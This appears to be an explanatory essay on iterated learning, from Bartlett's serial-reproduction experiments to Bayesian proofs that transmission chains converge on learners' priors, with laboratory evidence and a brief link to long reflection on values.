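# Iterated learning: why transmission chains drift to the learners' priors, and what that means for long reflection on values

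## What is a transmission chain, and what is a learner's prior?

Iterated learning is learning from someone who learned in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and people hear a rumour from others who heard it earlier. Researchers study this process with transmission chains, which are sequences of learners in which each learner receives material only from the previous one and passes on a version of it. They want to know what the material looks like after many steps and how much of it still derives from the source. The method goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who ran his first chains during the 1910s and described them in his 1932 book *Remembering*.

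### Bartlett's chains

Bartlett called his method serial reproduction. One participant read a short text and wrote it out from memory 15 to 30 minutes later. The next participant read that version instead of the original and did the same, and so on. Bartlett tried the method with folk stories, newspaper cuttings, passages of argument and drawings. According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, he got the idea from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics.

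His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet. Two young men go to a river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe invite them to a fight, and one goes. During the battle, a warrior says that the young man has been hit. He decides that his companions must be ghosts, and he feels no pain. He goes home and tells his story. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. Bartlett chose the story because its events are not connected in the way an educated English reader would expect.

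In one chain the "something black" became a black thing that rushed out of the man's mouth, and then a great black thing that flew out. The next reader made it his soul, which "fled black from his mouth", and moved the death from sunrise to sunset. The soul then lost its colour and became a spirit that left this world. In the last version the man simply died. No single reader changed much, but Wagoner points out that each change made the next more natural. Once the thing "flew", for example, it was natural to read it as a soul. A drawing of an Egyptian hieroglyph that represents an owl changed in a similar way. One participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which made it look like a tail. Later participants moved the tail to its proper place and added whiskers and a ribbon with a bow, until the drawing showed a black cat.

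Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, sum up Bartlett's results as loss of detail and assimilation to what people already know. Any noisy channel loses detail, but assimilation changes the material in a particular direction, which seems to come from the people in the chain. When Bartlett compared an English and an Indian group, each changed the story in its own way, and the Indian participants tended to elaborate more. In *Experiments on Remembering* (1932, reprinted 1995), Bartlett described the final version as a "thoroughly conventionalised form" that differs from group to group, so material with a common origin can end up looking quite unrelated. Nahari and colleagues (2015), whose study Wagoner reviews, compared chains that began with accurate retellings to chains that began with poor ones. The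 first retellings affected the course of the chains but not their end points.

Bartlett's evidence has well-known weaknesses. He printed selected examples and used no inferential statistics, and the memory researcher Henry Roediger complained in 1997 that Bartlett's book contains no true experiment. But in 1999, Bergman and Roediger used modern controls to repeat the version of the study in which one person recalls the same story several times. Over six months, participants remembered less and less, and major distortions made up a growing share of what they did remember.

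Ost and Costall's *Misremembering Bartlett* argues that readers are wrong to take Bartlett as showing that memory always distorts, because neither his data nor his theory supports this. Bartlett picked folk stories partly because he expected them to change, and he conceded that the experimental conditions favoured abbreviation. He also recorded cases of very accurate recall, such as a Swazi herdsman who could remember the exact details of cattle transactions. On Ost and Costall's reading, material that fits what a person already knows should survive more or less intact, while material that fits badly, but that the person can still absorb, should change. Paul's 1959 experiments are consistent with this. A version of "The War of the Ghosts" with its gaps filled in survived better than the original, and a story about secretaries, with familiar characters and actions, survived better than either.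 But Bartlett found changes in his more familiar texts too.

### What passes from one learner to the next

Bartlett's participants passed on a finished text, which changed mostly through memory and interpretation. In much of the later research, learners pass on examples instead. A child hears sentences, not the grammar behind them, and has to work out a system that could have produced them. Simon Kirby turned this process into a computer model in 2001, and Griffiths and Kalish (2007) built their mathematics on it in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. The first learner sees some utterances, forms a view about the language behind them, and uses that view to produce new utterances. The second learner sees only those new utterances. Each learner therefore has to infer a whole language from a handful of examples, and whatever the learner uses to fill the gap affects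 the utterances passed on.

People can also pass on a belief together with the reasons for it, as a teacher does when writing out a proof. The recipient can then check the steps and reject a bad one, which a list of examples does not allow. But the reasons can be lost as the belief is passed on. In Bartlett's chains, the argumentative passages lost their explanatory links and shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion, although the stories tended to gain such links as readers tried to make sense of them.

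A single person can also form a chain. When Bartlett asked someone to write out the same story again and again, in one case ten years later, he saw many of the same changes as in chains of different people, though less dramatic. In a study that Wagoner describes, Kay (1955) read the original story aloud again after every attempt so that participants could hear their mistakes, but their later versions stayed remarkably close to their own first version. This is uncomfortable for anyone who revises a view over many rounds, because the participants heard the original every time and it had little effect on what they wrote.

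### Hypothesis, data and prior

Bartlett explained his results by a schema, his term for an active organisation of a person's past experience. The modern theory replaces the schema with a more exact concept, the prior. A hypothesis is something a learner may come to believe, such as a rule, a language or a view. The data are the examples the learner sees. Usually several hypotheses fit the data equally well, and anything that makes a learner favour some of these over others is an inductive bias. The prior expresses this bias in numbers by giving each hypothesis a weight before the learner sees the data. The weights add up to one.

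Bayes' rule then fixes how the weights should change. The learner multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. The new weights are the posterior. For a hypothesis *h* and data *d*:

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

Griffiths and Kalish illustrate the rule with two languages whose only word is "Gavagai!", an example adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose speakers of language A shout the word only at rabbits, speakers of language B shout it at both rabbits and squirrels, and all of them make a mistake one time in ten. A learner starts with a prior of 80% on A and 20% on B. If the speaker shouts at a rabbit, the learner's beliefs don't change, because the shout is equally likely under both languages. If the speaker shouts at a squirrel, the shout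 has a probability of 0.9 under B and 0.1 under A. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.18 for B and 0.08 for A, so the learner's probability for B rises from 20% to a posterior of about 69%.

A second learner starts with a prior of 95% on A. After seeing the same squirrel, this learner still favors A, at 68%. A second squirrel lowers that to 19%. Both learners reason correctly from the same evidence, but the second needs more of it to change its mind. Griffiths and Kalish recommend reading the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. A learner can never adopt a hypothesis with a prior of zero, since no evidence can raise its probability.

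In Griffiths and Kalish's account, a learner's prior includes everything that affects how easily the learner comes to entertain a hypothesis, such as limits on working memory and what the learner has picked up in other areas of life. The prior need not be inborn or something the learner could state if asked. The theory requires only that people's learning come close to what Bayes' rule would give, not that they carry a list of hypotheses in their heads and update it.

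Some of this material can be recent. In a 2014 study, Wagoner and Gillespie had pairs of people recall "The War of the Ghosts" together, and several participants added that the hero was himself a ghost. Nothing in the original directly suggests this, and it does not occur in Bartlett's data. The researchers conjecture that the idea came from films such as *The Sixth Sense*, in which the main character discovers at the end that he is dead. If they are right, films had changed what these participants found easy to believe about the story.

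Even a good learner needs a prior. Data alone never single out one hypothesis, so a learner with no inductive bias could not generalise at all. How well a learner generalises depends on whether its bias suits the subject.

### One answer, or a stable spread of answers

A chain of such learners is a Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one. The tenth learner's language depends on the ninth's, and once the ninth's is known, the eighth's makes no further difference. In the simplest version, the probability of each change also stays the same from step to step. In Griffiths and Kalish's model, this means that all learners share one prior and one way of learning.

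Suppose that, however people learn languages A and B, a person who learns from an A speaker ends up speaking B one time in ten, and a person who learns from a B speaker ends up speaking A three times in ten. If a thousand separate chains start with B, an average of 300 will have A after one step, 480 after two, 692 after five and 745 after ten. If they all start with A instead, the average number with A falls to 900 after one step, 840 after two, 769 after five and 752 after ten. Both averages approach 750. When 750 chains have A, an average of 75 switch from A to B at each step and 75 switch from B to A, so the expected totals stay the same. This distribution, three quarters A and one quarter B, is called the stationary distribution. It depends on how reliably learners acquire each language, and not on which language came first.

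Each chain here keeps switching between A and B, staying with A for ten learners on average and with B for about three. Only the proportions across many chains are stable. Someone who looked at one chain at a single moment could easily mistake a temporary state for the final one, which is a good reason to run several parallel chains from the same original, the standard design that Mesoudi and Whiten describe.

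A chain can also reach a state it never leaves, which Griffiths and Kalish call a sink. Suppose people who learn from A speakers never make a mistake, while the others still switch three times in ten. Every chain then ends at A. If neither language ever changes into the other, there are two sinks, and the first learner's language lasts forever. The effect of the starting state always fades away if a chain can get from every state to every other and does not lock into a fixed cycle. It also fades away if there is only one sink and every other state can lead there, as in the first example.

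With error rates of one and three in a thousand, the stationary distribution is the same as before, but the chains take about 170 steps to close half the distance to it, and for a long time they will seem to preserve what they began with. Bartlett thought that his end products approached stability, but his chains were too short to show whether they had reached a sink or only a state that people rarely leave. Griffiths and Kalish proved that for one natural kind of Bayesian learner, the stationary distribution is the learner's prior.

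### The question about values

Value reflection is the repeated revision of one's values in the light of arguments, cases and one's own earlier conclusions. It is at least somewhat like a transmission chain, since each round begins with the results of the last. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would think. A realist who hopes to learn such truths by reflecting for a very long time has to ask whether the result would depend on the truth, on their starting point or on their own dispositions. Dispositions can lead a person away from their starting point. For example, someone might begin with their parents' views on punishment and end up far from them because of a lasting preference for simple principles. If reflection has sinks, where a person begins may determine where they end. If it has a single stationary distribution, the starting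 point eventually stops mattering and the person's dispositions determine the result. The truth could influence the result only by affecting the process somewhere, either through what the person encounters along the way or through the dispositions themselves.

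## Why does a chain of Bayesian learners end at the prior?

Bayes' rule gives a learner a posterior probability for every hypothesis, but to speak a language, the learner has to choose one. A sampler chooses each hypothesis with its posterior probability, so if language B has a posterior of 69%, a sampler chooses B 69% of the time. A maximiser always chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior, so in this case it chooses B every time. Which rule the learners use makes a large difference over a long chain.

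Griffiths and Kalish (2005) proved the first result, for a chain of samplers who all have the same prior, in *A Bayesian View of Language Evolution by Iterated Learning*. As the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner has a particular hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner saw.

### The proof

How likely a learner is to adopt hypothesis *i* from a teacher who holds hypothesis *j* depends on the data that the teacher happens to produce. The total probability is therefore a sum over every data set *d* that the teacher might produce:

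Q(*j* → *i*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d* | *j*)

Now imagine many parallel chains, and suppose that at some step the teachers hold the various hypotheses in exactly the proportions of the prior. Across all these teachers, a data set *d* turns up with probability P(*d*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(*d* | *j*) × P(*j*). The same P(*d*) is the denominator of Bayes' rule, so it cancels when we work out what share of the learners adopt *i*:

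Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(*i* | *d*) × P(*d*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(*d* | *i*) × P(*i*) = P(*i*)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all the data sets that *i* could produce add up to one. The learners therefore hold the hypotheses in the same proportions as their teachers did, which makes the prior a stationary distribution. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other and does not lock into a fixed cycle, the prior is the only stationary distribution, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

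A similar argument applies to the data. After many steps, the examples that learners produce have the same distribution they would have if each learner had ignored the teacher, drawn a hypothesis from the prior and produced examples from it. Griffiths and Kalish point out that this result also covers learners who produce new examples by averaging over all hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, instead of settling on one.

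The intuitive explanation is that the first data set is only a single piece of information, while the prior affects every step. The chain drifts to the prior even when each learner updates correctly on what the previous person produced, because that is the learner's only information about the first speaker.

### Two languages, with numbers

Griffiths and Kalish worked through an example with the two "Gavagai!" languages. Suppose the prior is 60% for A, whose speakers shout only at rabbits, and 40% for B, whose speakers also shout at squirrels. Rabbits and squirrels appear equally often. Speakers make a mistake one time in twenty, and each learner sees how the previous one reacts to a single animal.

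A learner who sees a rabbit stays at 60% for A. Silence at a squirrel raises this to 97%, and a shout at a squirrel lowers it to 7%. With a teacher who speaks A, these three cases have probabilities of 0.5, 0.475 and 0.025. The learner then adopts B with probability

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.475 × 0.034 + 0.025 × 0.927 = 0.239

If the teacher speaks B, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.359 that the learner adopts A. In both cases, more than four fifths of the switching comes from learners who see a rabbit, which gives them no relevant evidence, so they pick a language from the prior.

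The long-run share of A is 0.359 / (0.359 + 0.239) = 0.6, which is the prior. In a chain that starts with a speaker of B, the first learner has a 36% chance of speaking A, the second 50%, the third 56% and the fifth 59%. If the chain starts with a speaker of A instead, the figures are 76%, 66%, 63% and 60%. Each step multiplies the distance from 60% by 0.402, which is one minus the sum of the two switching probabilities.

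### What the proof assumes

The proof requires all the learners to have the same prior and learn in the same way. Otherwise, the proportions that one learner expects will not match those that earlier learners leave behind, and the terms no longer cancel.

The learners must also have a correct model of how their teachers produce data. In *Thomas' theorem meets Bayes' rule*, Ferdinand and Zuidema (2009) put several samplers in each generation and pooled their examples for the next one. Samplers who see the same data can still adopt different languages, so the pool may mix examples from two languages, while each learner assumes that they all come from one. The long-run distribution then matched the prior only roughly, and only when the prior was weakly biased and the hypotheses produced similar data. A large population does not cause this mismatch by itself. Griffiths and Kalish showed that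 if each learner learns from one random member of a very large population, the share of people with each hypothesis still approaches its prior probability.

For the chain to end at the prior, everything that helps a learner choose between the hypotheses must come from the previous learner. The situations that learners respond to can still come from the world, and in the 2005 version of the proof they do not depend on what anyone believes. Learners may see real rabbits and squirrels, but only the previous learner's response to them is evidence about which language to adopt. New cases therefore don't change where the chain ends as long as every judgment about them comes from inside the chain, though independent evidence about which hypothesis is right can change it.

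The assumption that learners sample is harder to judge. Griffiths and Kalish defend it by citing probability matching, the well-established finding that people often choose between options in proportion to how probable they are, even when they would do better by always choosing the most likely one. But they add that nobody had studied in depth whether people do this when learning language. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) raises the same question about language models.

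### How fast the starting point loses its influence

Statisticians already used this process as a computing method called Gibbs sampling, which draws random values from a distribution over several quantities when drawing them directly is too hard. The method starts with arbitrary values and redraws each quantity in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the values behave like draws from the full distribution. If the two quantities are a hypothesis and a data set, the method alternates between drawing a hypothesis given the data, as a sampler does when it learns, and drawing data given the hypothesis, as a sampler does when it speaks. The full distribution is then P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*), in which each hypothesis has its prior probability. Because the two processes are identical, known results about Gibbs sampling apply to the chain, including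 that its distance to the endpoint shrinks geometrically, as in the example with rabbits and squirrels.

How quickly the chain approaches the prior depends on how much each learner finds out about the teacher's language. With one animal per learner, it takes five learners to reduce the influence of the starting point to about 1%. With five animals it takes 41 learners, and with ten it takes about 290. More data make each learner more faithful to the teacher, so the chain takes longer to approach the prior, but in every case it still ends there, at 60% for A.

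Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in a simulation with 260 languages for four meanings. Four of the languages were compositional, with each part of an utterance standing for a part of the meaning. The other 256 were holistic, with an arbitrary utterance for each meaning. When the compositional languages together had half of the prior, they appeared about half of the time, whether learners saw one, three or ten examples. With ten examples, some compositional languages lasted for hundreds of steps. When their combined prior was only 1%, compositional languages became rare. This was surprising because earlier simulations had suggested that structured languages emerge thanks to the bottleneck, the limit on how much one learner passes to the next. The usual explanation was that people can learn a structured language from fewer examples, but for samplers the bottleneck affects only how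 fast the chain reaches the prior.

A realistic language has many more features, but convergence need not be very slow. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2014), in *Analyzing the rate at which languages lose the influence of a common ancestor*, modelled a language as a list of *n* yes-or-no parameters and found that the number of generations needed is on the order of *n* log *n*. With 20 parameters there are over a million possible languages, but *n* log *n* is only about 60, and the actual number of generations is some multiple of that.

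All these figures assume that the amount of data per learner stays fixed. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a chain can keep its first hypothesis indefinitely if the amount grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the chain in the rabbit and squirrel example starts with B, and every later learner should have at least a 90% chance of speaking B, their formula shows that 33 animals are enough for the first learner, 90 for the thousandth and 147 for the millionth. These amounts are enough because the chance of a switch falls so fast along the chain that the chances add up to less than 10%. This protects the chain's first hypothesis whether it is true or false.

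### Maximisers exaggerate the prior

Now suppose the learners in the two-language example are maximisers. After a rabbit they adopt A, because it has the higher prior, and after silence at a squirrel they adopt A too. They adopt B only after a shout at a squirrel. A learner whose teacher speaks A therefore adopts B 2.5% of the time, while one whose teacher speaks B adopts A 52.5% of the time. The long-run share of A is 0.525 / 0.55, or 95%.

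A prior of 90% for A gives the same result. A shout at a squirrel still makes B more probable, since 0.95 × 0.1 is larger than 0.05 × 0.9, so the learners make the same choices. At a prior of 96%, one shout is no longer enough. Every learner then adopts A regardless of the evidence, and A's long-run share is 100%. An observer who saw a long-run share of 95% could tell that these learners favour A, but not whether their prior was 51% or 94%. With samplers, the observer could tell, because the long-run share equals the prior.

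Maximisers nevertheless learn the teacher's language more accurately than samplers. If the teachers' languages follow the 60% prior, a maximiser adopts the teacher's language 77.5% of the time and a sampler 71% of the time. Maximisers make fewer mistakes, but nearly all of them go in the same direction, so they add up over the chain.

The exaggeration can be very large. *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language* (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) models languages with four meanings, each of which belongs to one of four classes. The meanings could be verbs, for example, and the classes ways of forming the past tense. A language is regular if all four verbs follow the same pattern. The prior made each regular language only 1.7 times as probable as one with a different pattern for every verb, and the four regular languages together had a prior of 2.3%. In the long run, maximisers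 spoke one of these four languages 58% of the time when each learner saw ten examples, 70% with six examples and 84% with three.

The bottleneck therefore does matter for maximisers, which helps to explain the earlier simulations, since many of their learning methods amount to maximising. Dowman and colleagues found that the strength of the bias often had no effect on the outcome, and that its ranking of the languages mattered most. They conclude that a weak bias may produce a near-universal feature of human languages. When they varied how often each meaning came up, irregular forms survived mainly among the frequent meanings, because learners saw enough examples of these to overcome their bias. English fits this pattern, since its ten most common verbs are all irregular in the past tense.

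Griffiths and Kalish compare the maximiser chain to a variant of expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a statistical model when some data are missing. The variant fills in the missing data with a random draw based on the current hypothesis, picks the hypothesis that best fits the completed data, and repeats. In a chain of maximisers, the examples passed from teacher to learner serve as the missing data. Because there are no real observations to fit, the process tends towards the peak of the prior. The long-run distribution should therefore centre roughly on the hypotheses with the highest prior, and spread further around them the more often learners switch hypotheses.

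This is only a rough guide, because statisticians had no exact result for a discrete set of hypotheses, and it sometimes fails. If nothing but squirrels turned up in the two-language example, the long-run share of A would be 50% for any prior between 5% and 95%. Ferdinand and Zuidema found a similar case with three hypotheses and priors of 70%, 20% and 10%. A chain of maximisers who each saw one observation spent a third of its time at each hypothesis. This happens, for example, if each hypothesis produces its own typical observation 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. One observation is then enough to outweigh the prior, even for the least favoured hypothesis. When each learner saw two observations, the shares became 83%, 15% and 3%, because two observations can favour different hypotheses and cancel out, and the learner then falls back on the prior. More data therefore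 made the prior matter more, the opposite of its effect in the model of verbs and past tenses.

### When a chain gets stuck

The theorem fails when a chain has more than one sink. Suppose only squirrels turn up and nobody ever makes a mistake. One reaction reveals the teacher's language with certainty, so every learner adopts it, which makes both languages sinks. The prior is still a stationary distribution, by the same algebra as before, but so is every other split between the two languages. A chain that starts with A stays there even if every learner has a strong prior for B. A very small chance of error makes the theorem hold again, but the chain may then approach the prior so slowly that it seems stuck.

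With more hypotheses, a chain can get stuck in the group of hypotheses where it starts, and the prior then determines only the shares within that group. Suppose four hypotheses have priors of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the first two never produce data that the last two could produce. A chain of samplers that starts in the first pair never leaves it and approaches shares of 57% and 43%, which are that pair's priors scaled up to add to 100%. A chain that starts in the second pair approaches 67% and 33%.

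Maximisers can also fail to reach hypotheses that have a positive prior. In the simulation with 260 languages, the holistic languages together had half of the prior, but with an error rate of one in twenty and only one or two examples per learner, no maximiser ever adopted one. Each compositional language had a much higher prior than each holistic one, and two examples were too few to make up the difference. When the compositional languages together had a prior of only 1%, they disappeared instead. Each had a holistic twin that paired the same utterances with the same meanings, so no amount of data could distinguish the two, and maximisers always chose the holistic twin because its prior was higher (0.39% against 0.25%).

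Griffiths and Kalish suspected that some earlier simulations of language evolution had sinks too. Researchers had often stopped these simulations when the language no longer changed, but a chain that can move between all hypotheses never settles permanently on one.

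## Do chains of people end where their expectations lie?

The theorem describes ideal learners, and people may not behave like them. To test this, researchers need a task for which they already know people's expectations, so that they can compare these with the chain's endpoint. Bartlett's stories don't allow this comparison because nobody had measured what his readers expected of a story.

### Rising and falling lines

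Learning how one quantity depends on another is a suitable task for testing this. People tend to guess at first that the two quantities rise together in a straight line, and this is also the relation they need the least training to learn. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) review this evidence in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*. The same three researchers had already used it in 2007 for the central test of the theory.

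The 2007 experiment involved 288 psychology students. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar, used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, and then saw the correct height. After 50 of these trials, the student did 50 more without feedback, half of them with bars that had not appeared in training. The student's answers then became the correct answers for the next student. The students did not know that their answers would train someone else.

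The researchers used four starting relations: a rising straight line, a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve and a random pairing of widths and heights. Each relation started eight chains of nine students. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, usually after a few students, including most of those that began with random pairs. The chains that began with a rising line kept it. Three chains ended with a falling line, two of which had begun with it and one with random pairs. One chain had not settled by the ninth student.

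These exceptions are consistent with the theory, because a chain of samplers should sometimes visit hypotheses that learners find less likely. A falling line appeared at some point in 11 of the chains. But 32 chains of nine students are too few and too short to show that the long-run share of each hypothesis matches its prior probability. The starting point may also still have had some influence, since two of the eight chains that began with a falling line ended with one, compared with only one of the other 24.

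The theory also predicts that a chain should approach the prior more slowly when each learner sees more data. Griffiths and colleagues worked this out for learners who each estimate an average from *m* observations. With each learner, the expected distance between the chain and the prior shrinks to a fraction *c* of what it was:

*c* = *m* / (*m* + *r*)

Here *r* is the variance of single observations divided by the variance of the prior, so it is large when observations are noisy or the prior is narrow. If *r* is 1, the distance halves in about three steps when each learner sees four observations, and in about 28 steps when each sees 40.

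To test this prediction, the researchers ran 15 more chains with bars and sliders, involving 135 people. Each chain began with a falling line and stopped when someone produced a rising line, or after 11 people if nobody did.

| What each learner saw | Chains that reached a rising line | Learners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bars, once each | 5 of 5 | 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 |
| 4 bars, ten times each | 2 of 5 | 7 and 7 |
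| 40 bars, once each | 2 of 5 | 4 and 8 |

Chains with four training trials changed faster than chains with 40, as predicted. The theory also predicts that 40 different bars should preserve the falling line slightly better than four bars repeated ten times, because a wider range of bars reveals more about the slope. No such difference appeared. The experiment may have been too small to detect one, or errors of perception and memory may have blurred the repeated bars so that they worked like many different ones.

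Most chains flipped from a falling line to a rising one between one person and the next, rather than tilting gradually. This suggests that people have separate expectations of rising and falling lines, with little in between. The chains stopped at the first rising line, so they cannot show that it would have lasted. The evidence that rising lines last comes from the 2007 chains that began with one and kept it. In six of the ten chains with 40 trials, the original falling line was still there after 11 people, so a chain can preserve its starting point for longer than most experiments run.

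### Categories with a known order of difficulty

A 1961 study by Roger Shepard and colleagues showed which categories people find easy to learn. Suppose objects differ in shape, colour and size, with two possible values for each. There are then eight different objects and 70 ways to choose four of them as a category. These 70 categories fall into six types. Type I depends on one feature, such as "all the black ones", and is the easiest to learn. Type II depends on two features, as in "black and round, or white and square". Types III, IV and V follow a rule about one feature, but with an exception. Type VI, in which no two members share more than one feature, is the hardest.

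Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, used drawings of amoebae whose nuclei varied in these three ways. Each chain consisted of one person's successive answers. The person saw two members of a category and picked from the 15 categories that contained both. The computer then drew two members from the chosen category for the next round. Each person completed six chains of ten rounds, one starting from each type. These were mixed with control trials, in which the examples came from randomly selected categories instead of the person's earlier choices.

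People's choices settled into the same pattern by the second or third round, wherever the chains began. The prior that best fitted the choices gave about 69% to Type I, 14% to Type II and 18% to the other four types together. In a second experiment, people saw three members and had only five categories to choose from. The chains moved much more slowly, as the theory predicts, and were still changing after ten rounds. A model of Bayesian samplers predicted the proportions at each round, with correlations above 0.99 in both experiments.

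These correlations are less impressive than they look. The researchers estimated the prior from the same people's choices, so the correlations test whether the model describes how the chains move, not whether it has the right prior. The researchers also left out 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment and nine of the 73 in the second because these people seemed to answer at random.

The order of difficulty found in earlier research provides an independent check on the fitted prior, and the two match except for Type VI. There are only two Type VI categories but 24 of Type V, so in the first experiment each Type VI category had about six times the prior probability of each Type V category, although people find Type VI harder to learn. Griffiths and colleagues suggest this is because people had to remember the examples in the earlier studies, but in this one could see them on the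 screen with all the possible answers, which may have made the symmetry of Type VI easier to notice.

### A bias that single learners hardly show

Chains can also reveal a bias that is almost invisible in individual learners. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, taught 30 students names for six moving objects. Each object appeared ten times, and most had two names that alternated at random, such as one name three times and the other seven times. Afterwards, the students chose between the two names ten times for each object. On average, their choices came close to the frequencies they had heard. When they had heard a name three times, they chose it 3.6 times, and when they had heard it five times, they chose it exactly five times. Only six of the 30 students stuck to a single name for every object.

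Another 50 students then did the same task in ten chains of five, with each student's choices setting the frequencies for the next. By the fourth student, every object in every chain had only one name. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* reviews a similar experiment by Smith and Wonnacott, in which unpredictable variation also disappeared from the chains, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

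The mathematics explains how a bias can be hard to see in one learner and still decide where the chain ends. In Reali and Griffiths's model, the prior works like *k* imaginary hearings of each name. A learner who has heard a name *x* times in ten will on average estimate its frequency as

(*x* + *k*) / (10 + 2*k*)

A learner expects the two names to be about equally common if *k* is above 1, and expects one name to dominate if it is below 1. A value of 0.026 best fitted the students' choices. With this value, a learner who hears a name three times in ten estimates its frequency as 30.1% on average, which shows almost no bias. But in the long run, the same prior would lead to 93% of objects having the same name on all ten trials.

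Reali and Griffiths used coin flips to test the objection that passing answers along a chain makes any material more regular. They chose coins because people normally expect them to be fair. The experimenter secretly switched to a coin with two heads or two tails, so the first person in each chain saw nine flips land one way and one the other. Each person then predicted ten new flips, and these predictions determined what the next person saw. In nine of the ten chains, the predictions moved towards an even split. In the remaining chain, the first person saw nine tails and one head and predicted ten tails, so the next person saw only tails and the chain stayed at the extreme. Reali and Griffiths could explain this with a prior that makes a fair coin very likely but leaves about 5% for a strongly biased one.

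### Similar learners with different endpoints

In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008), people learned an "alien" language with names for 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving sideways, bouncing or spiralling. At first every picture had its own random name. Each person trained on about half of the pictures and then typed names for all 27. These names became the language for the next person. Many participants didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

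Four chains of ten people each began with 27 names and ended with two, four, four and five names. The remaining names covered groups of similar pictures. In one chain, everything that moved sideways was called *tuge* and everything that spiralled was called *poi*, while the names of bouncing objects depended on their shape. Late in some chains, people reproduced the names of all 27 pictures without a mistake, although they had trained on only half of them, because the language had become simple enough to work out from a part of it.

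In a second experiment, the researchers made one change to simulate the need to communicate clearly. If a name covered several pictures, they kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next person's training, without telling the participants. The four chains now ended with 12, 12, 16 and 23 names. In one of them, by the ninth person, nearly every name had separate parts for colour, shape and movement.

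Students in both experiments received essentially the same task, so the different endpoints must come from what the researchers filtered out. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only if learners have a correct model of how their data arise. But an endpoint can therefore reflect a hidden filter as well as the learners' expectations, and the learners may not notice. Kirby and colleagues also argue that people were not simply copying the structure of their native language, since that would not explain why the two experiments ended so differently. Native language or other expectations may still have played a part. In all four chains of the first experiment, the names stopped distinguishing colours, and earlier research had found that people expect words for objects to refer to shape rather than colour.

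Unlike the experiments with lines and categories, this one had no independent measure of the learners' prior. It shows that languages become easier to learn as people pass them on, but not that the long-run share of each language matches the learners' prior.

### Measuring expectations nobody can state

If chains end at the prior, researchers can use them to measure priors that people cannot put into words. They start many chains from random material and treat the distribution of endpoints as an estimate of the prior. Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott did this for musical rhythm in *Integer Ratio Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* (2017). A listener heard a repeating pattern of three time intervals with random lengths and tapped along. The computer then played the tapped rhythm back as the next pattern, and the listener, unaware of this, tapped along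 again.

American listeners drifted towards rhythms whose intervals form simple whole-number ratios, such as 1:2:1, where the middle interval is twice as long as the others. The Tsimane', an Indigenous people in Bolivia, drifted towards different simple ratios. According to MIT News, these ratios match the few existing records of Tsimane' music.

In *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024) extended the method to 39 groups in 15 countries, from city dwellers to Indigenous communities. Every group's chains clustered at ratios of small whole numbers, but the weight of each ratio differed between groups, often in ways that reflected local music. The endpoint therefore seems to depend on both what all the groups share and what people learn from their culture. If the same is true of values, people from different cultures could reflect in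 the same way and still end up with different values.

The choice of participants matters. McDermott told Medical Xpress (2024) that students around the world, and people tested online in countries such as Brazil and India, look much more alike than people in general, presumably because they hear more Western music. The experiments with lines, names and invented languages drew almost all their participants from students and other members of university communities. Their endpoints are evidence of what these groups expect, and other people may expect something different.

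The match between rhythm priors and local music also doesn't show which causes which. People may expect certain rhythms because they grew up with them, but music passes from person to person, so it should drift towards what its listeners expect. Colour words raise the same problem. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) gave people labelled examples from invented systems of colour terms and asked them to classify other colours. As the systems passed along the chains, they came to resemble patterns common across the world's languages. This might be because people share biases that shape languages everywhere, or because the participants already spoke a language with such a pattern.

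*Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* (Badham, Atkin and Castro, 2019) describes an experiment that avoids this problem, because the researchers created the expectations themselves. They first taught people to classify imaginary fish by size, and different groups learned different sizes. Each person then saw a fish very briefly and tried to reproduce its size, and the next person in the chain saw that reproduction. Each group's chains converged on the size that the group had learned. Here the expectations must have determined the endpoint, because the groups differed only in their training.

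### Expectation, memory or habit?

Expectations are only one influence on what people produce. People also forget things, make mistakes in carrying out what they intend, and have habits such as preferring certain keys on a keyboard. Any of these could pull a chain in a particular direction.

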